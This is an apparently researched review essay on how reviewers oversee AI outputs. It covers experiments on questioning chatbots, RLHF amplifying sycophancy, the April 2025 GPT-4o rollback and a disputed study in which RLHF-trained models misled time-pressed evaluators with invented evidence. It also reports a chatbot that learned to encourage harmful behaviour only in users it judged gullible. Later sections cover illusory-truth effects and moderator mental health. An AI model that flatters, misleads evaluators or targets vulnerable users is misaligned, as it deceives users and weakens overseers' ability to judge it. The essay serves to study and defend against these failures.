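People who questioned GPT-3.5 without the two arguments did worse than they would have by copying its answers. The group that read both arguments did about as well as GPT-3.5, but the researchers found no reliable overall difference between the two groups.

Reading both arguments helped when GPT-3.5 was wrong. It made people more cautious about GPT-3.5's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in that answer would have ended up about 74% confident after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. This caution is a hindrance when GPT-3.5 is right, which may be why reading both arguments produced no clear gain overall. People who read both also gave probabilities that were slightly further from the truth on average. The benefit on wrong answers comes from an unplanned analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

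Whether a company should show reviewers both sides therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the payment memo, wrongly approving the request is probably much worse than delaying a sound one by a day, so a reviewer should read the case against granting access. But the system requesting access should not write that case. GPT-4 had no goal that depended on the answers to the Lojban questions, whereas a system with such a goal could write a weak objection to make its own memo look stronger.

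Earlier experiments found that judges do better with two opposed advisers than with one. But the single adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges benefited from this sort of procedure when the single adviser was a leading model that chose its own answer. Most reviewers work with a system that chooses its own answer and is usually right.

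The experiment also provides the best evidence for questioning the system. Each of the 192 participants had one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. In 40 of those cases, the participant had got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by asking in several ways, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 had simply supported the correct answer during the conversation. So questioning exposed about a fifth of the errors, but the false approval rate was still above 60%. Questioning will probably work less well with newer models if they contradict themselves less often.

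### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research the questions online instead of conversing with GPT-4. The 106 participants, all British freelancers, worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each possible answer, read a long answer by GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave final estimates. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

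Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer. Their final answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants. Each person did about 16 hours of research in total and was no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence had already risen when they read the answer, and it rose again after they looked for mistakes. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. Several participants said they had concluded that the AI was correct because they found nothing to contradict it.

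That reasoning is sound only if the reviewer would probably have found a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never casts doubt on a correct answer. If 20 minutes of searching would expose a wrong answer four times in five, finding nothing should raise the reviewer's confidence to about 94%. If it would expose a wrong answer only one time in five, confidence should rise to 79%. A non-expert researching surgery or the law of evidence is probably much closer to the second case. The researchers had also reworded questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for them directly.

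The participants were laypeople, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Recchia and colleagues accept that experts, or people whose material is easier to check, might do better. A finance manager with the company's accounts open is far more likely to spot an error than a freelancer reading about hearsay.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

Randazzo's team advises companies to check AI outputs outside the chat and to have separate AI systems criticize them. Ferrazzi and Smith argue in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* that a reviewer who challenges a model in the same thread is no longer independent of it. Reviewers should therefore check an output against evidence from outside their conversation with the system under review.

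None of these studies compared people who checked inside the chat with people who checked outside it, so the rule rests on indirect evidence. Costello and colleagues could reverse the effect of a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory by correcting it afterwards, so good evidence may still help a reviewer whom the system has already persuaded.

Recchia and colleagues' main experiment shows that the rule is not enough. Their participants looked outside the conversation, but they searched for support for an answer they had already read, often in sources they couldn't properly judge. Outside evidence is useful when it would reveal a mistake and the reviewer would recognize it. The company's accounts meet both conditions for the payment memo's count of late payments, while a general web search about payment systems would not.

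The system under review should not choose the checks. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer, even though GPT-4 had no reason to hide anything. In the first wave, participants who received those questions did worse than those who didn't. A company would do better to write its own list of checks before any memo arrives. For a request for payment access, the list might include looking for late payments in the accounts, reviewing the access the system already has, and calling the finance director.

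The rule takes time, but its more serious drawback is that the system may be the only source of an explanation for its work. Perhaps nobody at the company knows why the system needs wider access to payments.

The reviewer could still ask questions but treat the replies as leads to check. "Which payments were late because you lacked access?" should produce a list of invoices to look up, whereas "Are you sure?" will only produce more argument or a retreat that is equally hard to interpret. A colleague could even ask the questions and pass on only the invoice numbers, so that the person deciding never reads the system's arguments in its own favor. Some explanations will contain nothing to look up. The reviewer then has to treat those requests as unsupported, and the company will turn down some that were sound.

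## Training on human approval: the GPT-4o rollback and a disputed experiment

A verdict on the payment memo can affect the system's later memos, because developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of earlier outputs. This training makes approved outputs more common, whether or not they deserved approval, so a reviewer who approves a misleading memo can help to produce more like it.

### How approval becomes a reward

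The standard way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works as follows:

1. People judge a collection of the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt.
2. Developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.
3. The model under training writes many new answers and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

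The reward model learns from what people approved, including answers they approved by mistake. If hurried readers prefer confident answers, the reward model will score them highly, and the model under training will give more confident answers without necessarily being right more often.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF worsens sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is false. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The term r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

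Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some question are flattering, and each scores one point more than the rest. With β at 0.7, the share of flattering answers rises to 33%. Doubling β raises it to 50%, and tripling β raises it to 67%, so a modest preference among the people who gave the judgements becomes the model's usual behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a habit more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, the habit is correlated with higher values of e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of training. Under light training, this means that answers showing the habit score higher on average. They found in experiments that such reward gaps are common. A habit that the original model almost never shows grows little at first, since training that would raise a habit from 20% of answers to 33% would raise one from 0.1% to only 0.2%.

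### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

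OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

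Before release, the update generally did well on the company's standard test sets. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results. It released the update despite the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

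By Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Such tests at OpenAI measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the company had just started to train on. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers deserve them. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to please its expert testers, so their impressions were more independent.

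OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. This seems inconsistent with a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

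OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That rule would have stopped the April update if the company had been willing to apply it to a version users liked. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

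A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is usually saying that they liked an answer, while a reviewer's job is to decide whether it is right.

### Paid evaluators and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people whose pay depended on judging models' outputs correctly. They trained small models, which are now very old, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem.

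The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes for each answer, so they could at best skim it. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves.

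None of these people supplied the rewards for training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions. The general model was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

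The false approval rate rose in all three settings:

| Setting | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(These figures cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test they wrote, whereas wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were self-contradictory less often.

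Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### Flaws in the training code

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard pipeline that did nothing to encourage misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had set out to build on the experiment, but in December 2025 they published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, which argues that major bugs may have caused much of the effect. The critique later appeared on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

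Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when models they had trained with the original code picked the same letter in about 98% of answers. They then found that the reward model in the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It could score an argument on whether it sounded right, but could not check the answer against the story.

The model under training received the story, but the code cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it classified 86 to 88% of the cut stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so, which left more convincing arguments as almost the only way to score higher.

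The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may reward dense code, which could be one reason evaluators found the trained model's programs hard to read. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

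Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. When they ran the original code, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped, as in the original experiment. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 (which can take in much longer texts), and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

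This seriously weakens the original result, but the cause is less clear than the critique suggests. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the problem of missing and shortened stories while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they had expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing stories therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although the critique's summary attributes it entirely to them. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether the new model or the new prompts had removed the pattern, and they argue that the original finding is fragile either way.

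They also did not repeat the human evaluations. Training could make a model more accurate while making its remaining mistakes more convincing. A model that is right 72% of the time still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people approve those wrong answers more often than they would have before training.

Wen's team replied that they had limited the reward model's information by design, because human judges with little time can't check a long article either. They added that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these choices.

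The reply has some merit, since reviewers often approve things they can't check. But the human evaluators in this experiment could search the passage, while the reward model did not have access to it. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore better illustrates what can happen when rewards come from a judge that can't check anything than what to expect from ordinary RLHF.

Both sides agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues also accept that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when paid annotators supply the judgements, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

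### What the reviewers could have checked

A designer should therefore assume that training on approvals will push a system towards whatever wins approval. How much of that will be misleading probably depends on whether the reviewers could have found the mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies this reasoning to invented references. Reviewers can distinguish real references from invented ones only by checking them, a laborious step that training on preferences leaves out.

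Training on reviewers' verdicts should teach the system to get its figures right if the reviewers compare each payment memo with the accounts. If they approve memos based on the explanation, the system should instead learn to write explanations that sound good.

Having reviewers who are good on average may not be enough to prevent manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll (who also co-wrote the critique) and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, as few as 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug abuse. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints in their background information that they were gullible, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity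 than they had before training.

Two percent of a 50-person review team is one reviewer. The simulated users gave much clearer hints than a memo-writing system would probably get, so the result mainly shows that such targeting is possible. It is still a good reason not to tell a system which reviewer will read its memo.

A company might not notice bad verdicts in its training data either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a random 10% of the human preferences used to train a reward model, and the model's accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Unlike these random reversals, persuasive outputs would push many verdicts in the same direction, and a reward model would learn those errors as if they were real preferences.

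Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts may not expose the problem. Wu also had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. On some trials, the page swapped in the answer they had rejected before asking them to justify it. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had turned down.

### Keeping some verdicts out of training

One way to fix the weakness in OpenAI's A/B test is to reserve some reviewers' verdicts for measuring the system and never use them to reward it.

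Suppose a company has several candidate models and one in five is honest. Its reviewers pass 90% of honest models and 20% of dishonest ones. If the company has not trained the models on these verdicts, a pass raises the chance that a model is honest from 20% to 53%. If it trains on the verdicts until dishonest models pass as often as honest ones, the chance stays at 20% after a pass.

But training on the verdicts might also make more of the models honest. If it raised the honest share from 20% to 60%, the company would be better off than with 53%, even though its test had become useless. That much improvement is plausible when reviewers can check what they approve, but there is little reason to expect it when they can't.

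Keeping a few ordinary reviewers' verdicts out of training would probably achieve little. The trained models in Wen's experiment misled evaluators who had no part in the training, probably because the rewards came from judges with similar weaknesses. It makes more sense to hold back verdicts based on evidence the other reviewers don't look at. For example, the company could train on its reviewers' everyday verdicts while a finance manager audits a sample of memos against the accounts and keeps the results from the people doing the training. Memos with planted errors could serve the same purpose.

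Even these verdicts lose some of their value if the company uses them to choose among many versions. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a habit more common, much as training does. If a fifth of answers are flattering and flattery always scores highest, the highest-scoring of four will be flattering 59% of the time. Releasing the finance manager's favorite of a dozen versions carries a similar risk. A fixed pass mark is safer. If the company discards each failure and tries an unrelated candidate, the 53% in the example still applies to the first one that passes, but not once engineers start adjusting the next version to fix what the manager objected to.

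Holding back the manager's verdicts has a drawback, because training on them is also most likely to make the system accurate. A company with few careful verdicts could train on most of them and hold back a random sample. It could use that sample to check whether the system had learned to satisfy the manager, but not to find mistakes that the manager can't see.

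## Content moderators who came to believe what they reviewed

A reviewer can start to believe a false claim after seeing it many times, even if nobody has asked them whether it is true. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Phoenix, Arizona. They described colleagues who had come to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and two said they had begun to believe them too.

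### Accounts from Phoenix

One of these two, whom Newton calls Randy, said he watched so many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack that he came to believe them. He also came to think that several gunmen carried out the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, though the FBI found there was only one. The other had begun to question parts of Holocaust history. A moderator called Chloe said her colleagues were horrified by the Parkland school shooting at first, but some began to doubt it as more conspiracy posts appeared. They stopped working and looked the theories up online. Six moderators told Newton that conspiracy theories were often well received at the site.

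Randy's account is fairly good evidence that his beliefs changed, since he described the change first-hand and named the material that convinced him. But a dozen interviews can't show how common this was among the site's 1,000 or so moderators. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019), suggests that every large workplace may have one or two conspiracy enthusiasts, and that the reporter may have sought them out to make a better story. If one adult in a hundred already doubted the official account of 9/11, a site of this size would have had about ten doubters before anyone reviewed a post. This could well explain a colleague who promoted the idea that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't fit Randy or the Parkland doubters, who changed their minds while doing the job.

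Besides repeated exposure, stress and persuasion by colleagues could also have changed the moderators' beliefs. Newton's follow-up newsletter, carried by MacSurfer, cites the psychologist Mike Wood, who says that people find conspiracy theories more plausible when they are under stress or feel they lack control over their lives. Cognizant timed its moderators' breaks closely and could fire them for a few errors a week. The flat-Earther was also recruiting colleagues. The interviews can't separate the effects of these pressures from those of the posts.

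Randy and the flat-Earther both worked in quality assurance, checking other moderators' decisions. A second reviewer who reads the same material is exposed to the same influence, so adding one may not help much against this kind of damage.

Facebook's audits would not have caught a change in a moderator's beliefs. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of them. The resulting "accuracy" score measured only how often the auditors agreed with him about Facebook's rules, so moderators could believe the conspiracy videos they reviewed and still reach the 95% target.

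### Why repeated claims seem truer

Since the 1970s, psychologists had been studying the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement they have seen before as truer than a new one. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition can therefore make a statement more believable without any supporting argument, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments used arguments.

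Knowing the truth gives people surprisingly little protection against repeated false claims. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, gives the example of the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal, which repetition makes more believable even to people who know that the cheetah is the fastest.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found that repeating a statement raised ratings of its truth by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect. At that size, a typical repeated statement seems truer than roughly 64% of new ones. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations.

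Researchers disagree about whether repeating absurd claims makes people believe them more. Brashier and colleagues cite evidence that repetition may increase belief even in the statement that the Earth is a perfect square, while Ye and colleagues describe the effect as unreliable for extremely implausible statements.

### The experiments at TaskUs

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested whether moderators are susceptible too. They worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 of its moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts:

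1. Each moderator read 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false, and rated how interesting they were.
2. They filled in questionnaires about themselves and their way of thinking.
3. They rated the accuracy of 48 headlines on a six-point scale. These were the same 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Lin and colleagues report this difference of 3.2 percentage points as a 7.1% increase, because 3.2 is 7.1% of 45.3. For a moderator with 16 repeated headlines, it amounts to about half an extra headline rated as true, on average.

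In their abstract, Lin and colleagues describe this as the effect of moderators' exposure to false claims at work, which is a little misleading. The 7.1% covers true and false headlines together, and the moderators saw them in a rating task, not in their normal queue. Repetition raised belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones, so someone who reviews the outputs of a mostly accurate system may pick up more true beliefs than false ones this way.

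The moderators could still tell true headlines from false ones. They rated true headlines 0.66 points higher on the six-point scale, while repetition raised ratings by only 0.10 points. The effect of repetition was much smaller than Randy's change of mind about 9/11, but it came from a single earlier reading, whereas Randy had watched such videos for about a year.

### Judging accuracy at first reading

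Lin and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. When people first read each headline, some were asked to rate how accurate it was instead of how interesting it was. The researchers tested this on the public in India and the Philippines, then on a new group of TaskUs moderators. The table shows how many points repetition added to the perceived accuracy of false headlines.

| Group | People | After rating interest | After rating accuracy |
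|---|---|---|---|
| Public, India | 997 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Public, Philippines | 1,184 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Moderators | 239 | 0.09 | about −0.06 |

(The last figure is a subtraction from the published estimates. A negative number means that repeated false headlines seemed slightly less accurate than new ones.)

The remedy removed the effect in all three groups. The result for moderators is the least certain, partly because the group was small. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the survey software did not record which version of the task they had been doing.

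The experiment took place in one session, with only the questionnaires between the two sets of ratings, so it can't show whether judging a claim still protects a moderator days later, or after they have seen it 50 times.

The companies involved also had an interest in the result. Four of the eight authors work for TaskUs and a fifth works for Google, and TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* presents the study as the work of the company's research division. A moderation company benefits from finding that its staff's problem has a cheap solution. However, Lin and colleagues preregistered their main analyses and published their data. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report the same pattern in settings with little advertising and in settings with a lot.

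A bigger limitation comes from earlier work by Brashier and colleagues. In one experiment, 68 students rated statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of old and new statements on a six-point scale. A final quiz measured which of the relevant facts each student knew.

Among students who had first rated how interesting the statements were, repetition raised belief in falsehoods by 0.29 points when they knew the correct fact and by 0.14 when they did not. Rating truth first removed the effect for facts the students knew but did not help with facts they did not know, where repetition still added 0.15 points. Asking people about accuracy seems to work by making them use what they already know. It may have worked for the TaskUs moderators because they had been living through the pandemic and probably knew something about COVID-19.

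It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. Brashier and colleagues still found it after two days, again only for facts the students knew. Ye and colleagues conclude from this and a later study that it disappears after about two days.

### Warnings, labels and corrections

The meta-analysis allows a rough comparison of several remedies. Each number is the size of the illusory truth effect in standard deviations, so a good remedy brings the number close to zero or below.

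| Remedy | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging truth at first reading | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| General warning before first reading | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| General warning before the final rating | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| A sign that a specific claim is false | −0.18 | 0.43 |

(In the first row, the comparison is with people who did an unrelated task, such as rating interest.)

Telling people in advance that some of the claims would be false made no significant difference, although Brashier and colleagues cite research in which a warning cut the effect in half. The null result is still a reason to expect little from a training session that tells reviewers to be careful. Newton had suggested such training for Facebook's moderators, along with a reference guide to popular conspiracy theories. The guide looks like the better idea because it deals with particular claims.

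Marking specific claims as false worked much better on average, but the effect varied widely by method. Ye and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* (2026) gives an effect of −0.90 when researchers corrected false claims after participants had finished reading them, meaning that participants believed those claims much less than new ones. The effect was −0.21 when researchers attributed claims to an unreliable source, 0.01 when they introduced claims with words such as "it is unlikely that", and 0.27 when they used a plain "false" label. The last figure was not reliably lower than the effect with no label.

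These figures rest on small numbers of results, seven for the later corrections and five for the labels. They also mostly compare separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap. Still, a company that wants to protect its reviewers should probably explain afterwards which claims were wrong, rather than rely on a red "false" tag next to a claim.

### Policy checks and truth checks

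Miguel had to decide whether each post broke Facebook's standards and, if so, which one, but not whether the post was true. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers for hate speech or leaked personal data is in the same position. They can do the job perfectly while reading hundreds of false statements that nobody has asked them to assess.

People who review AI outputs may be more likely than Facebook moderators to see the same false claim repeatedly, because a model that gets a fact wrong once may well get it wrong in thousands of answers. Facebook moderators see posts by many people with different beliefs, while someone who reviews a single model sees the same tendencies all day.

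Suppose the AI requesting access to the payment system also writes a weekly report, which a reviewer checks only for confidential data. In every report, it mentions that payments are late because it lacks access. By the time the company asks this reviewer to decide on the access request, they may have read that explanation 20 times without considering whether it was right, and it will feel like common knowledge.

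The obvious change is to add a question to the review form about whether the claims are true. Since this seems to help only when the reviewer knows the relevant fact, the form should also include a "don't know" option. The company could send the claims marked "don't know" to someone who can check them, such as the finance manager, and later tell every reviewer who read a false one the correct fact. This kind of correction did best in the meta-analysis.

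Truth ratings would also help the company notice when its reviewers' beliefs were changing, which Facebook's audits could not do. It could have reviewers rate the same few false claims every month and see whether the ratings rose. Newton similarly suggested adding a question or two about conspiracy content to a survey that Facebook was planning.

Judging accuracy takes time. In one of Brashier's experiments, people took an average of 5.6 seconds to judge whether a single sentence was true. Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day, so judging one sentence per post could take him nearly 40 minutes a day. Reviewing chatbot answers could take longer, because each may contain a dozen claims. Lin and colleagues suggest asking moderators about accuracy only occasionally. This would take much less time, but the people in their experiments who rated accuracy did so for every headline they would see again.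 It remains untested whether occasional questions protect reviewers against the claims they aren't asked about.

### Rotation and limits on repetition

A company could instead reduce how often each reviewer sees the same claim, either by moving people between systems and subjects or by having a filter count repeated claims. These studies didn't test either approach. The meta-analysis can't show whether either would work, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies in which people saw a statement more than once before rating it.

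Rotating reviewers could even backfire. Suppose a false claim appears in 60 outputs. Three reviewers would each see it 20 times, while 30 reviewers would each see it twice. If belief grows steadily with every reading, rotation keeps anyone from becoming deeply convinced. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect did build up over several exposures. But if the first reading or two produces most of the effect, 30 people get nearly all of it instead of three.

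Time away from a claim may not quickly undo the effect either. In studies that left more than a week between the two readings, the effect was 0.25, which was not significantly smaller than in studies that tested people later the same day.

A filter that limits repetition would need to recognize a claim in different words. An AI system rarely phrases things the same way twice, so a filter that matches exact wording would miss most of the repetition. Ye and colleagues found that repeating only the gist of a statement worked at least as well as repeating it exactly, although few studies had tested repetition of the gist.

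If the filter can recognize recurring claims, the company might do better to send each one to a person who knows the subject every time it appears than to rotate reviewers. The finance manager, for example, can check the claim about late payments against the accounts once and recognize it after that. This approach relies on the reader already knowing the answer, which is the one condition under which judging accuracy clearly helped.

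## Psychological injury among content moderators and AI testers

Disturbing material can make a reviewer ill even if they believe none of it. The main concern is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include unwanted memories, avoiding reminders and feeling constantly on guard. Since 2013, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis has listed repeated exposure to details of traumatic events on a screen as a possible cause of PTSD, provided the exposure is part of the person's work. It is less clear whether text invented by an AI system would count, since it describes no real event.

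### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. The first surveyed 166 moderators, whom the researchers sought through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The second compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. The researchers also gave those 45 people clinical interviews and repeated them three months later.

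| | Moderators abroad | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | not measured | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | not measured | 15.8% | 0% |

("Probable" means that a person scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for a likely diagnosis.)

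Five of the 19 US moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. If the questionnaire overstated PTSD as much abroad, the true rate there would be about 5%, which is within the range Gauthier and colleagues give for the general population (0.2% to 8.4%). Nineteen people are too few to make that ratio reliable. Still, the 26% is better read as the share of moderators who should see a clinician than as the share who have PTSD. On both questionnaires, the gap between the US moderators and the comparison group was small enough to be due to chance.

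The largest difference in the US study, in PTSD symptoms, partly reflects who was eligible for a rating. On an interviewer's scale from 0 to 80, the moderators averaged 5.61 and the comparison group 0.04. The gap is 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.50), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because of the material they reviewed, while only one person in the comparison group did. That person scored 1, and the other 25 apparently counted as zero. Even the moderators' average was well below the level of a clinical illness.

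The interviews give somewhat better evidence on depression. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did. The paper reports this as a risk 8.22 times as high, but a ratio to zero cases depends entirely on how one adjusts the zero. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some of those episodes may have come earlier. After three months the groups no longer differed on depression.

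Both samples were volunteers, and people who are struggling may be more willing to answer a survey about mental health, or may already have quit their jobs. The researchers collected the data between 2021 and 2024, partly during the pandemic. Microsoft paid for the work, though Gauthier and colleagues say it had no role in the design or analysis. They also say that the results do not show that moderation causes illness.

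Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided the problem of relying on volunteers by surveying 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company. About a quarter had moderate to severe distress, and the average score on a 40-point distress scale was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier sample of the general population. These results are also self-reported, but differences between the moderators who answered and those who didn't probably don't explain the whole gap.

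### Hours of exposure

The hours that moderators spent on distressing content barely predicted their symptoms in either of Gauthier's samples. The standardised coefficients were between 0.06 and 0.17, and none was distinguishable from zero. (A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that people one standard deviation higher in hours scored half a standard deviation higher in symptoms.) Stress in daily life and avoidant coping, such as drinking or refusing to think about a problem, were much stronger predictors, with coefficients of up to 0.55 and 0.34 respectively. Moderators who thought their company cared little about wellbeing were more depressed, but not more likely to have symptoms of PTSD.

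Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" were the strongest predictor, which is unsurprising because they are close to being a symptom of depression. Workplace culture matters more to a company because the company can change it. But depressed people may judge their employer more harshly, and in the US study, moderators' initial ratings of their workplace did not predict their symptoms three months later, while stress and avoidant coping did.

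Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, probably because their employers limited it. The weak result for hours may reflect this narrow range, so it doesn't show that exposure is harmless. A study of drivers who all kept between 25 and 35 miles an hour would also find little connection between speed and accidents.

Spence and DeMarco compared a wider range of exposure. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month, and 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The researchers call this a dose-response effect, which they had also found in an earlier survey. But it looks more like a step than a steady rise, because weekly or monthly exposure added only about 0.2 points to rare exposure. Nearly all of Gauthier's moderators probably already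 saw distressing content often enough to be above that step.

This comparison is weakened because the survey asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing. Someone already unwell may find more of the same queue distressing, so some of the association could come from poor mental health increasing reported exposure. Spence and DeMarco also found that about half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. They suggest this was because the company had designed a support service specifically for moderators.

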